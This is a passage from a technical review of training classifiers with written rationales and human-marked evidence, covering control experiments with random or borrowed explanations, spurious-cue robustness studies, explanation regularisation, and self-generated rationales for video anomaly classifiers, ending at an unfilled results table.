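Real explanations kept a clear lead on each of the other six sets. Their average error was 0.0125, compared with 0.0161 for the random task words and 0.0180 for labels alone.

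### Problems with the conversation experiment

Three language models, not people, produced the reference ratings on those six sets. Each model rated every conversation with four different prompts, and the average of the 12 scores became the label. One of the three, Mixtral 8x7B, also merged the 12 explanations into one. The explanations and the ratings therefore come from the same models, and a student given the explanations may be learning those models' habits. For example, if the three models tend to mark down repeated phrases, explanations that mention repetition will help the student predict their ratings, whether or not an expert would care about repetition. This would also explain why real explanations had a clearer lead on the model-rated sets than on the expert-rated one.

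The expert ratings are reliable but probably leave out most of the difficult cases, because Shah and colleagues kept only the conversations whose two expert raters agreed perfectly on all three qualities. The label-only student came closer to the experts (0.0175) than did the averaged ratings it was trained on (0.0310). A student can smooth out some of the noise in its labels, but it isn't clear why it should improve on them this much.

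Test loss was lower with explanations in all 18 pairs. The error of the ratings themselves was also lower in every pair except naturalness on CoQA, a collection of question-and-answer dialogues. For that pair, squared error was 0.0211 both with and without explanations, and average absolute error rose from 0.0888 to 0.0945 with them.

Shah and colleagues also tested students on collections they had not been trained on. For naturalness, they mention one case in which explanations increased the squared error, when a student trained on chats was tested on film dialogue. Their results include two more, in which a student trained on a different set of chats did worse with explanations on film dialogue and on product questions. There are two more exceptions for staying on topic and none for comprehensiveness. Across all three qualities, explanations reduced the error in 141 of 147 comparisons,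 increased it in five and made no difference in one. The advantage is consistent, though the paper's text overstates it.

Two smaller experiments suggest that the details of the argument mattered little. Students did nearly as well when Shah and colleagues cut the explanations to the first 25 to 50 words, which usually state an overall verdict. Students also did about as well with explanations of the rater's level of confidence as with explanations of the conversation's rating. The two kinds probably share many words.

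### Reasons borrowed from other examples

Random words lack both grammar and any connection to the example, so a cleaner control is to give each example a complete rationale from another example. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* used this control in October 2026 on a classifier that decides whether a chatbot prompt is safe.

The student, a language model with 400 million parameters, was trained on about 29,000 prompts with human labels. A model with eight billion parameters was given each prompt and its label and wrote a one-sentence reason for the label, which the student learned to write after its verdict. The researchers checked 50 of the reasons and found none that would have fitted another prompt with the same label. They then trained students on three substitutes for these reasons: one fixed sentence for every prompt, a reason from any other prompt, and a reason from another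 prompt with the same label.

The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe prompts that the student flags and the share of safe ones that it clears. Each figure is the average of 9 to 15 training runs:

| Text after the verdict | Balanced accuracy | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (label-only) | 78.7% | 0% |
| Fixed sentence | 78.2% | none |
| Another prompt's reason, any label | 80.3% | 42% |
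| Another prompt's reason, same label | 81.1% | 60% |
| The prompt's own reason | 82.7% | 100% |

Extra tokens alone produced no gain. Reasons about the wrong prompt kept around half of the gain from reasons about the right one. This is close to the result of the conversation experiment, where words from any explanation kept 45% and words from same-rating explanations kept 53%. The tasks, students and measures all differed, so the closeness of the match is partly chance, but it makes the general pattern more believable.

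The borrowed reasons also reduced false alarms on harmless prompts that look dangerous. The rate fell from 66.0% to 44.3% when the reasons came from prompts with any label, and to 40.7% when they came from prompts with the same label. With each prompt's own reason, it fell to 29.1%.

The smaller differences in accuracy are less certain. The advantage of reasons from any label over label-only training could be as small as 0.16 points. The researchers also ran the controls on a later version of their software than the other students, and they warn that a difference of less than half a point between versions could change the conclusion about each substitute.

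*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* summarises work on small medical models by Martinelli and colleagues (2026), who got a similar result with the rationale before the answer. Rationales that matched their questions worked better than rationales reassigned among questions.

### Regularisation

Shah and colleagues attribute the benefit of random text to regularisation, which means keeping a model from fitting its training examples too closely. They compare it to adding noise to images when training a vision model. Label-only students often began to overfit after one pass through the data, with their loss on the test set rising as training continued. The test loss stayed level for students trained with explanations.

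How could meaningless words have this effect? One possibility involves the software that adjusts the weights. Both Shah and colleagues and the researchers on prompt safety used AdamW, which scales each adjustment by the recent size of the gradients, the signals that indicate which way to move each weight:

change in weight ≈ learning rate × m / √v

Here m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. The gradients from random words point in all directions, so they mostly cancel out in m, but their squares add up in v. The label's signal is then divided by a larger number, much like lowering the learning rate. A fixed sentence has this effect only briefly, because it produces almost no gradient once the student has memorized it.

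The prompt-safety results fit this explanation. The student learned the fixed sentence within a few hundred of its 1,818 training steps and gained nothing from it, while the borrowed reasons remained hard to predict until the end. Halving the label-only student's learning rate also raised its accuracy by 1.67 points, almost the same as the 1.68 points (42% of 4.00) that borrowed reasons from any label added. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a better learning rate could replace this part of the benefit. The researchers did not retrain any student with reasons at the lower rate, so the advantage of real reasons over a well-tuned baseline is still unknown.

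Regularisation should help only a student model that would otherwise overfit. It harms a student that has not yet learned its labels properly, by distracting it from them. This may be why rationales lowered the scores of Shi and colleagues' students until the researchers averaged the label and rationale losses separately. Adding random text to a classifier's training data is therefore not a safe default.

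### Extra supervision and reasoning

Regularisation can't explain why a prompt's own rationale works better than one taken from another prompt, since the student has to learn to predict the text in both cases. For the prompt's own rationale to work better, it has to teach the student something about the input. *Multi2AV-Safety* states this condition mathematically for a safety classifier that trains on rationales but doesn't use them as input when predicting a label.

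 In the notation of *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), g is the gradient of the label loss and a is the gradient of the rationale loss, both taken over the weights that the two tasks share. If λ is the weight given to the rationale, a small training step of size η changes the label loss by about

−η × (g·g + λ g·a)

The first term is the progress that label-only training would make anyway. The second depends on whether the two gradients point the same way. If learning to write "bear" trains the student to detect animals, and detecting animals helps it label clips, then g·a is positive and the label loss falls faster. If the rationale trains the student to detect details that don't distinguish the labels, g·a can be negative. If the words are chosen without regard to the clip, g·a should be near zero on average.

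This account fits the results of Wadhwa and colleagues well. Scrambled rationales and selected key tokens both depend on the question and kept most or all of the gain, while words chosen only for their similarity to the answer added nothing.

The benefit of random task words over dictionary words is harder to explain. The student can't learn from them which conversations are natural, because they contain no information about any particular conversation. They might still make the student more familiar with the ideas that raters use, such as repetition and tone, or they might just be less harmful noise than dictionary words. The experiments so far can't distinguish between these explanations.

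Label-first students show little sign of learning to reason step by step, since scrambling the rationales destroys the steps but lowers accuracy by only about a point. That conclusion applies to questions with a fixed set of answers, and most of those questions need one relevant fact. It shouldn't be extended to arithmetic, where the student uses the intermediate results it has written down.

Shah and colleagues measured how uncertain their student models were about the next word after each of 32 layers. Students trained with explanations were more uncertain than label-only students in the later layers, and usually slightly more certain in the last one. They infer that students trained with explanations deliberate, considering more possibilities before deciding. Wadhwa and colleagues found nearly the opposite in GPT-2. In 80% of the correct answers they examined, the label-first student gave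 the right label a probability above 0.6 by layer 32, compared with layer 39 for the rationale-first student and layer 44 for the label-only one. The models and methods differ, so both measurements could be right, but together they don't support a general claim about deliberation.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* also mentions an account from earlier work. A student inclined to call the bear clip normal assigns more probability to a reason such as "The lawn is quiet" than to the actual reason. This raises the loss on the clips the student would get wrong, so training concentrates on hard examples. The experiments with substitute texts did not test this account.

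### Larger students

The largest student in these control experiments has seven billion parameters, so the results may not apply to larger ones. The earlier paper *Show Me How It's Done* fine-tuned models of several sizes on explanations. Detailed explanations helped the smaller models more, while the larger ones gained almost as much from any form of explanation, whatever its length. If that trend continues, the exact content of a rationale should matter less for larger students.

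The training method may matter as much as the number of weights. The prompt-safety students described above used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Writing a reason raised their accuracy by 4.00 points. When the researchers trained all the weights of the same model, the gain was only 1.27 points, and the data were compatible with no gain. They tested the substitute texts only with LoRA, so the shares of 42% and 60% might not hold for full training.

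Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on models that learn from a prompt instead of from training (*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*). They gave four models worked examples with explanations, then swapped the explanations among the examples or replaced them with explanations from another dataset. The models tolerated the mismatch to some extent, but part of the benefit depended on the explanations matching their examples.

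## Whether explanations steer classifiers away from misleading cues

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from test data that resemble the training data. On such data a classifier can score well by relying on a misleading cue, so training it on rationales that point to better evidence may not raise its score. Any benefit should appear on test data where the cue no longer predicts the label.

### How a cue hides behind test accuracy

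A spurious cue is a feature of the input that correlates with a label in the data but doesn't cause it, such as the grey tint of night-vision video. Suppose a collection has 100 abnormal clips, 90 of them filmed at night, and 100 normal clips, 10 of them filmed at night. A classifier that uses only the tint gets 180 of the 200 right, or 90%, while one that uses what happens in the clips might get 85%. The tint classifier would also score higher on more clips from the same collection. But in a new collection, where half of the clips with each label were filmed at night, its accuracy would drop to 50%, while the other classifier could stay near 85%.

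*Mind the instructions* (2023) reports that fine-tuned models often fit accidental patterns in one dataset and usually fail when the data change. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024) adds that systems that answer questions about images rely on such patterns with no obvious drop in their scores on standard tests.

Researchers can check whether a classifier relies on a misleading cue by testing it on out-of-distribution data, where the cue no longer correlates with the label, or on the ordinary test examples where the cue points to the wrong label. In the collection above, those examples are the 10 abnormal clips filmed by day and the 10 normal clips filmed at night, and the tint classifier gets all 20 wrong.

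### Written rationales against planted cues

In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) created misleading cues by filtering the training data until a chosen feature predicted the label perfectly. For example, they could keep only offensive posts that mention a username and inoffensive posts that don't. GPT-3 trained on such data labelled a harmless post about a new Planet of the Apes film as offensive, possibly because it was addressed to "@AnonymousCookie".

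In the main experiment, Ludan and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters and is now several generations old. Each run used 1,000 examples, with either labels alone or human-written rationales followed by labels. The planted cues were the length of the text, a first verb in the present tense, a plural first noun, and membership in a group of similar texts formed by a program, which people would find hard to notice. The 500 test examples for each task had the natural mix of features.

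| Task | No cue, label-only | No cue, rationale-first | Planted cue, label-only | Planted cue, rationale-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which sentence makes sense (ComVE) | 97.0% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 91.7% |
| Whether a claim is true (CREAK) | 84.2% | 85.0% | 69.1% | 79.1% |
| Whether one statement implies another (e-SNLI) | 91.6% | 89.2% | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| Whether a post is offensive (SBIC) | 79.0% | 75.0% | 67.9% | 70.4% |

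With a planted misleading cue, rationales raised accuracy by 10 points on CREAK and 13 on e-SNLI, but made little difference on the other two tasks. The average gain across all four tasks is about 6.3 points. The paper reports 6.9 because its text misstates the CREAK gain as 12.1. Without a planted cue, rationales lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks.

Ludan and colleagues also measured the correlation between the model's predictions and the cue, which is 1 if the predictions always follow the cue and 0 if they are unrelated to it. Rationales lowered the average correlation from 0.384 to 0.167. This is better evidence than accuracy alone because it directly measures how closely the predictions follow the cue.

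The benefit depended on how strong the cue was. When the researchers weakened one of the e-SNLI cues, rationale-first training did better only while the correlation between the cue and the label was above 0.8. Few natural cues are likely to be that strong. Other cues were so easy to learn that classifiers relied on them even when trained with rationales. When text length predicted whether a post was offensive, accuracy was 50.4% with labels alone and 53.4% with rationales, both close to chance.

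Rationales helped small models less than large ones when there was a misleading cue, and hurt them more when there was none. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 2.7 billion parameters, gained 1.8 points in the first case and lost 13.2 in the second. The 13-billion-parameter model got 95% of the largest model's gain.

Rationales that GPT-3 wrote after seeing the correct labels also raised accuracy, by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human-written ones. Seeing the labels first may do less harm here than in the dementia experiment. A writer explaining why a claim is true has no reason to mention that the claim is long, so even a mediocre rationale directs training towards something other than the cue.

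### Written rationales against cues already in the data

Ross, Peters and Marasović (*Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2022) studied cues already in the data. In a set of commonsense questions, for instance, the word "fountain" appears in correct answers more often than chance would explain, so a question with "fountain" in a wrong answer is "hard". They found 43 such features in the commonsense questions and 3,496 in a set of natural language inference problems. The strongest was word overlap, because a statement that repeats most of another's words is usually implied by it.

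They trained more than 700 models of six types, with 140 to 774 million parameters. The models learned to give the label first and then a human rationale, and each example also appeared once with its label alone. For the inference task, they varied the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The table shows the results for BART-large, one of the larger models, with 1,000 examples. In the last column, the rationales belong to other examples.

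| Test set | Label-only | Change with rationales | Change with mismatched rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 84.62% | +1.05 | −0.59 |
| Hard examples from the ordinary test | 73.82% | +2.04 | −2.51 |
| Examples that people edited to change the label (CAD) | 71.20% | +1.75 | −2.11 |
| Examples that exploit sentence structure (HANS) | 50.18% | +0.44 | +0.86 |

The gains are modest, and the gain on hard examples has a standard error of 0.91 points. With more training data, the gains often turned into losses. Every model type except BART-large got worse on some of the robustness tests. Both sizes of T5 did worse on HANS with rationales at every amount of data. With 1,000 examples, though, the HANS scores were so close to guessing (50%) that small changes mean little.

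On the commonsense questions, most gains on hard examples were no larger than the noise. With the full 7,598 training examples, rationales tended to hurt all the models except BART-large and GPT-2-large. BART-large's accuracy on hard questions rose by 2.2 points when the rationales explained why the right answer was right, but fell by 3.7 points when they explained why the other answers were wrong and by 1.7 when they did both. Shortening the longer kinds of rationale did not turn these losses into gains. Ross and colleagues describe a similar trend in other models, but GPT-2-medium did slightly better with the combined kind (+2.1) than with reasons for the right answer alone (+0.9).

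Accuracy on the ordinary test would not reliably have revealed the damage, because the effect of rationales on that test was sometimes only loosely related to their effect on a robustness test, with correlations as low as 0.496.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Ludan and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples, and Ross and colleagues also found gains on natural language inference with that amount of data. Both found that larger models of the same family benefit more. But the studies also differ in how strong the cues are and in whether the rationale comes before the label, and neither separates the effects of these factors. The experiments of Ross and colleagues are the closer match for someone with plenty of labels and no single overwhelming cue, although their models are tiny by current standards.

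### Mismatched rationales and later work

Ludan and colleagues also gave each training example a rationale from another example with the same label. Averaged over three cues and two tasks, these mismatched rationales raised accuracy by 2.85 points, 28% of the 10.25-point gain from the real ones. The exact share is uncertain because the paper gives two label-only accuracies for the present-tense cue on e-SNLI, 85.8% and 76.0%. Using the earlier set of e-SNLI results for that comparison raises the share to about 38%. Ludan and colleagues suggest that irrelevant text might distract the model from the cue.

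On CREAK, mismatched rationales seem to have reduced reliance on the cue less than real ones did. If signs are ignored, the correlation between predictions and the cue averaged about 0.40 for mismatched rationales, well above that for real ones. The signed average was lower for mismatched rationales (0.116) than for real ones (0.253) because one of the three mismatched correlations was −0.427, which cancelled out much of the other two.

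In the experiments of Ross and colleagues, mismatched rationales made most scores worse than training on labels alone. They may have shuffled the rationales without regard to the label, so that some contradicted it. These results don't support using irrelevant text as an easy defence against misleading cues, although such text kept around half of the gain from rationales in some ordinary fine-tuning experiments.

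More recently, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (October 2026) tested this in a prompt-safety experiment that included harmless prompts whose wording makes them look dangerous. The real reasons reduced false alarms on these prompts, and reasons borrowed from other prompts with the same label achieved 69% of that reduction, so most of it didn't require the right reason for each prompt.

*StarFT* (2025) uses text to discourage models from adopting spurious rules during fine-tuning, and reports more consistent robustness across many benchmarks. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (2025) studies models that learn from examples in a prompt, without changes to their weights.

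### Training on marked evidence

A written rationale never tells the classifier which part of the input to use. Marked evidence can do so more directly, through a method called explanation regularisation. A program computes how important each word or image region was to the classifier's prediction, and training penalises the classifier when these scores differ from the human marks:

L = L_label + λ L_expl

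L_expl = (1/n) Σᵢ |sᵢ − eᵢ|

Here sᵢ is the importance score of word i, eᵢ is the human mark for it, n is the number of words, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Each eᵢ is 1 divided by the number of marked words if word i is marked, and 0 otherwise, so the marks add up to 1.

Take the invented review "Saw this wonderful film Friday", labelled favourable, in which a person has marked "wonderful" and "film". Suppose that favourable reviews in the training data happen to mention Fridays, and that the classifier has learned to use the word:

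| | Saw | this | wonderful | film | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human marks | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Importance before | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Importance after | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

Before the change, the penalty is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.28. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.80, the label loss is 0.22, and with λ = 1 the total is 0.50. After the change, the penalty is 0.08. If losing the "Friday" cue lowers the probability to 0.75, the label loss rises to 0.29, but the total falls to 0.37, so training favours the change. With λ = 0.1, the total would rise from 0.25 to 0.30, and the classifier would keep using "Friday".

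The calculation assumes that the scores reflect what the classifier uses. If they don't, training can lower the penalty by changing the scores while the classifier still relies on "Friday".

### Whether the classifier uses the marked words

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested this by checking each classifier with importance scores not used to train it. They trained on short film reviews and tested on longer film reviews and on reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon. The marked words came from applying an earlier rule to people's ratings of individual phrases.

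They trained with three kinds of score. The simplest is attention in the last layer, the weights the model uses to combine information from different words just before its decision. Attention rollout combines attention weights from all layers. Input × gradient estimates how much each word affects the output. For the independent check, they used other methods, including DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the whole model.

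They also trained each version in two ways. Joint training minimises the combined loss above. Forced training minimises the label loss but requires the penalty to stay close to the lowest value the model can reach.

In the table below, the match with human marks is roughly the chance, in percent, that a marked word gets a higher score than an unmarked one. The last column is the mean F1 score across the four out-of-distribution sets, with each set's score averaged over 15 runs.

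| Training | Match, score used in training | Match, DecompX | Out-of-distribution F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | – | 57.5 | 90.1 |
| Attention, joint | 78.6 (from 35.6) | 57.8 | 91.0 |
| Rollout, joint | 28.7 (from 27.9) | 57.4 | 90.9 |
| Input × gradient, joint | 53.8 (from 50.7) | 57.6 | 90.4 |
| Attention, forced | 87.6 | 56.8 | 89.8 |
| Rollout, forced | 89.1 | 81.3 | 88.1 |
| Input × gradient, forced | 81.5 | 64.8 | 82.0 |

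Joint training on attention makes the attention scores match the marked words far better and raises F1 on new kinds of review by about a point. But the DecompX scores match the marked words hardly any better, so there is little sign that the classifier uses those words more. Attention can match the marks without this change because the model's lower layers mix information between words. By the last layer, the position of "wonderful" may already hold information from "Friday", so attending to that position no longer means using the word "wonderful".

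Joint training on rollout improved F1 almost as much, though neither the rollout scores nor the DecompX scores came noticeably closer to the marks. Forcing rollout or input × gradient scores to match the marks did change what the classifier used, but F1 then fell below that of label-only training. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that relying more on plausible words does not seem to cause the out-of-distribution gains.

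That conclusion seems right for these data, with some caveats. One independent method, ALTI, showed a small increase after joint training on attention, from 59.0 to 64.5. The gains are small and come partly from fewer bad runs. Some of the losses may reflect unstable training rather than the marked words, since F1 on the longer film reviews varied between runs by a standard deviation of 15 points when the researchers forced input × gradient explanations to match those words. The rollout results were much steadier. The experiments cover only one model and one task, sentiment, and force the match almost as far as possible, so a milder preference for the marked words could still help.

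### Irrelevant markings on questions about images

Another way to test whether marked evidence matters is to mark the wrong evidence, as Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) did in *A Negative Case Analysis of Visual Grounding Methods for VQA* for systems that answer questions about images. They used VQA-CPv2, a dataset whose common answers differ between the training and test sets. If most couches in the training set are brown, a system can learn to answer "brown" without using the image, and it will fail when most couches in the test set are green.

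Two earlier methods, HINT and SCR, trained a system to rely on the image regions that people consider relevant, and raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points. Shrestha and colleagues retrained both with irrelevant regions, by reversing the human importance scores, and with random ones:

| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
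| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changing during training | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The whole gain remained, so it couldn't have come from relying on the relevant regions. The versions also tended to get the same questions right and wrong. Training on relevant regions did make the systems rely on them more often, but even then, the region with the most influence on the answer was among the three most relevant for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

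Shrestha and colleagues argue that any such penalty interferes with learning the common answers. HINT's accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9%. Its test accuracy also fell, from 64.4% to 61.3%, on a related dataset whose common answers don't change between training and testing. To test this idea, they devised a penalty that uses no marks and pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. It reached 48.9%. This resembles the regularising effect of random text in written rationales, but it helps only if relying on the common training answers lowers accuracy on the test set.

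However, these tests may have understated how much the marks can help. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that the systems rely on another program's description of each image region, which often lacks information it should contain. Marking the couch doesn't help a system identify its colour if the description omits it. Reich and Schultz found that the methods can work much better when the evaluation corrects for this.

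### Markings that do help

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, got a gain that random markings could not reproduce. Their method uses the marks in four ways. The system must answer correctly when it receives only the marked regions, and be unsure when it receives only the unmarked ones. Its importance scores must be near zero for unmarked regions, and must line up with the human scores overall. Out-of-distribution accuracy rose on all three datasets:

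| Training | Simulated scenes (CLEVR-XAI) | Real images (GQA) | Real images (VQA-HAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 36.80% | 31.80% | 28.76% |
| Random regions blanked out, no marks | 39.08% | 31.65% | 29.34% |
| VISFIS with human marks | 43.78% | 34.88% | 31.21% |
| VISFIS with random marks | 33.28% | 29.93% | 27.51% |

Accuracy on familiar data also rose, by between 1.2 and 3.0 points, a gain Shrestha and colleagues did not find with HINT or SCR. The last row shows that wrong marks do harm, but random marks are too easy a control because they teach the system to answer from arbitrary regions and to be unsure about regions that may contain the answer. Blanking out random regions is a better comparison, and VISFIS still beats it by 4.7 points on the simulated scenes. With LXMERT, a stronger model, the gain over label-only training on those scenes was only 1.1 points (from 73.76% to 74.83%).

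Even here, part of the benefit does not depend on the marks. Training on the marked regions alone, without the other three requirements, raised accuracy on the simulated scenes from 36.80% to 40.91%. Blanking out random regions achieved 55% of that gain.

VISFIS succeeded without making explanations more plausible overall. On the simulated scenes, the correlation between the system's importance scores and the human ones fell from 0.29 with label-only training to 0.23 with the full method. Ying and colleagues found that plausibility correlated with accuracy only when the explanations were also faithful. They judged faithfulness by keeping or removing the regions that the explanation rated highly and measuring how much the prediction changed. Among the most faithful explanations, the system was right about 90% of the time when the explanation matched human marks perfectly and about 12.5% of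 the time when it disagreed with them completely. Among the least faithful, plausibility had almost no relationship with accuracy.

This fits the film-review results. There is no reason to expect better answers from training that changes only how an explanation looks, but VISFIS also trains the system on altered images, where the answer must depend on the marked regions. This result doesn't prove that better reasoning caused the gain, since hard questions could lead to both poor explanations and wrong answers.

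Tests of whether a system is "right for the right reasons" were also poor predictors of out-of-distribution accuracy. Across many models trained on the simulated scenes, ordinary test accuracy had a correlation of 0.863 with out-of-distribution accuracy. Adding measures of how the models treated marked and unmarked regions lowered the correlation to 0.852. Someone worried about a spurious cue should therefore test on data without that cue rather than rely on these measures.

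### Mixed results across tasks

The broadest comparison for text is *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025). It covers four models with 110 to 160 million parameters and 14 versions of six datasets, for tasks including sentiment analysis, hate speech detection and natural language inference. Its training penalty compares the words people marked with the model's attention in the last layer. Ferreira and colleagues found that this attention score was the easiest to improve without changing what the model uses.

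Average F1 rose in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task, about what chance would produce. The improvement was consistent across runs in only ten of those 27, five with BERT and none with GPT-Neo. Each combination had only three runs.

Kamp and colleagues tested models on recognising whether a sentence contains an argument, a task where models tend to learn the vocabulary of particular topics instead. Marking the evidence raised BERT's F1 by 14% when the test sentences came from new topics, but by only 1% on familiar topics. This was BERT's best result, and it fits what we would expect if marked evidence steers a model away from misleading cues. The other three models did not improve reliably on either version, so the gain may depend on something particular to BERT. Kamp and colleagues also did not try irrelevant marks to see whether the location of the marks mattered.

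They also looked for a way to tell in advance which marks would help. Sufficiency compares the classifier's confidence in a label when it reads the whole text x with its confidence when it reads only the marked words r:

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | r)

If the classifier is 80% confident after reading a whole review and 90% confident after reading only "the greatest family-oriented", the value is −0.10, and the rest of the review was a distraction. Kamp and colleagues found no reliable relationship between low values and greater benefit from training on the marks, although one would expect it. Stricter marks are not necessarily better either, since for hate speech, marking every word that any annotator had chosen mostly worked better than marking only the words all of them had chosen.

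*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports that its new training method beat both label-only training and a penalty on gradients at every training-set size, on three datasets with strong spurious cues. The paper concludes from this that its models learn the most from the explanations they are given. Higher accuracy alone can't establish that, because HINT and SCR also improved accuracy with random regions.

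### What plausibility costs in accuracy

Even if marked evidence doesn't protect a classifier from cues, someone might accept a slightly less accurate classifier in return for explanations that make more sense to people. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, measured this exchange. Their loss is

L = w₁ L_label + w₂ L_marks, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

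L_marks does not involve importance scores. It trains the classifier to give the correct label a higher score when it reads only the marked words than when it reads random words from the same text. If g is that score, m is the marked text and the sum covers m and the random samples s, the loss for one example is

L_marks = −log [ exp g(m) / Σₛ exp g(s) ]

If the marked words score 2 and two random samples score 1 and 0, the fraction is 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. Raising the marked words' score or lowering the others reduces the loss.

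Resck and colleagues varied the weights, looking for classifiers that no other classifier beat on both losses. They then chose one for each combination of model and dataset and compared it with label-only training. To measure plausibility, they used LIME, a program that deletes random words to estimate each word's effect on the prediction, and compared its scores with the human marks on a scale from 0 to 100. Each cell gives the change in accuracy and then the change in plausibility, both in points:

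| Dataset | DistilBERT | BERT-Mini | Word-frequency model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | −0.80, +1.11 | −0.84, +2.46 | −9.35, +6.96 |
| Film reviews | −0.28, +0.50 | +0.28, +0.39 | +0.56, +0.85 |
| Sentiment of tweets | +0.09, +1.32 | +0.37, +0.64 | +0.24, +0.40 |

Both measures improved in five of the nine cases. The largest gain in plausibility came with by far the largest loss of accuracy, more than nine points. The small changes may partly reflect luck, because the researchers picked these classifiers by eye from plots of the test results. Small average gains can also hide larger gains on some examples. DistilBERT's explanations already matched the marks perfectly on about half of the hate-speech examples, and plausibility rose by 3.3 points on the others.

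Resck and colleagues argue that a trade-off is unavoidable, because moving a model towards the human rationales moves it away from the parameters that best fit the labels. This is true of the loss on the training data, but accuracy on new data can still improve, because the parameters that best fit the training labels may rely partly on spurious cues.

Performance falls further the more strongly a classifier is pushed to match the marks. When Ferreira and colleagues forced rollout scores to match them, the match rose from 27.9 to 89.1, and F1 on familiar reviews fell from 92.95 to 90.78. That loss might be acceptable where people must check the classifier's decisions, but the classifier also did about two points worse on unfamiliar reviews, where the marks were supposed to help.

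## Training video classifiers on their own rationales

A classifier has even more chances to learn a misleading cue from video than from text, because a short clip contains thousands of visual details and usually has a one-word label. To address this, Xu and colleagues had a video model describe its training clips in writing, then trained it first on those descriptions and then on the labels. Their method, Rationale-Bootstrapped Fine-Tuning (RB-FT), scored higher than label-only training on both of their datasets, but the test sets were small and the descriptions may not have worked as reasons.

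### How a video model labels a clip

Xu and colleagues used the seven-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL and the newer Qwen2.5-VL, two open models from Alibaba. They sampled one frame per second, at no more than 360 × 420 pixels. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the newer model cuts each frame into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, processes the frames in pairs, and merges every four neighbouring patches into one visual token. Two maximum-size frames give about 195 tokens, so a 20-second clip gives about 1,950. The language part of the model takes these tokens and a written question as input and generates the label as text, such as "abnormal".

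Some information never reaches the model. If a thief grabs a parcel in half a second, the theft may fall between two sampled frames. The model also has no audio input, and a video may be hateful because of what is said in it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), whose *MultiHateClip* is the source of the hateful videos, stress that recognising such content takes several kinds of input.

Labels are scarce in both datasets. SmartHome-Bench has 1,203 clips, so its labels carry at most about 1,200 bits, and the model has to learn both the look of the footage and the annotators' conventions from them. Under Zhao and colleagues' guidelines, a squirrel in the yard is normal but a raccoon is abnormal, and a dog outside with its owner is normal but one left alone outside for a long time is abnormal. In Xu and colleagues' industrial example, a model that learned the word "defective" from web pictures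 of torn clothes and dented cans won't connect it with a hairline crack in a turbine blade.

*Revisiting Classifier* (2022), an earlier paper, compared video classifiers that started from the wording of the labels with classifiers that had to learn each category from scratch. Those that started from the wording did better by 5 to 54 percentage points, with the largest advantage where data were scarcest. Models such as Qwen2.5-VL already benefit from a label's meaning, because they write the label as a word they know.

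### The two stages of RB-FT

RB-FT starts with the untrained model and the "Smart Home Security Expert" prompt, which requests four things for each training clip:

- the subjects, such as wildlife, intruders or vehicles;
- their attributes, such as species, size or clothing;
- their actions, including any contact with the property;
- the scene, including the lighting and the surroundings.

For the bear clip, the model might write that a large black bear walks across a back garden at night and sniffs at the door. The prompt does not include the clip's label and nobody filters what the model writes, so if it mistakes the bear for a dog, it will train on a description of a dog.

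The first stage fine-tunes the model to produce these rationales. The second stage starts from those weights and trains on the same clips, each paired with a short classification question and the correct label. The losses are L₁ and L₂ from two-stage training, summed over all the clips.

Each stage makes one pass through the data, with 16 clips per update. The learning rate for the model's image-processing part is a fifth of the rate for its language part.

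Researchers had trained video models in two stages before RB-FT. *Fine-tuned CLIP Models are Efficient Video Learners* (2022) first adapted an image model to video and then, for tasks with little data, trained only its prompts. *Distilling Vision-Language Models on Millions of Videos* (2024) started with short captions and moved on to instructions. Unlike these methods, RB-FT has the model write its own training text, without using the labels. The self-training method that Wang, Yeung and Zohar present in *Video-STaR* (2024) does use existing video labels.

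It isn't obvious that a model can learn anything from its own unfiltered text. Suppose it samples rationales from its own probabilities and then trains on them under the same prompt. The average adjustment to its weights is then

Σᵣ P(r | v) ∇ log P(r | v) = ∇ Σᵣ P(r | v) = ∇ 1 = 0

so at the start of training the adjustments cancel out. In practice they probably don't cancel completely. Text generation usually favours the likeliest words, so training on the output makes the model surer of what it already tends to write. The first stage may also build the habits of the security-expert prompt into the weights, where the short question in the second stage can benefit from them. Either way, the rationales contain nothing about the clip that the model couldn't already produce. If they help, they do so by making its existing knowledge easier to use.

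### Results on two datasets

These are the results on home-camera clips:

| Model and training | Accuracy | F1, normal | F1, abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
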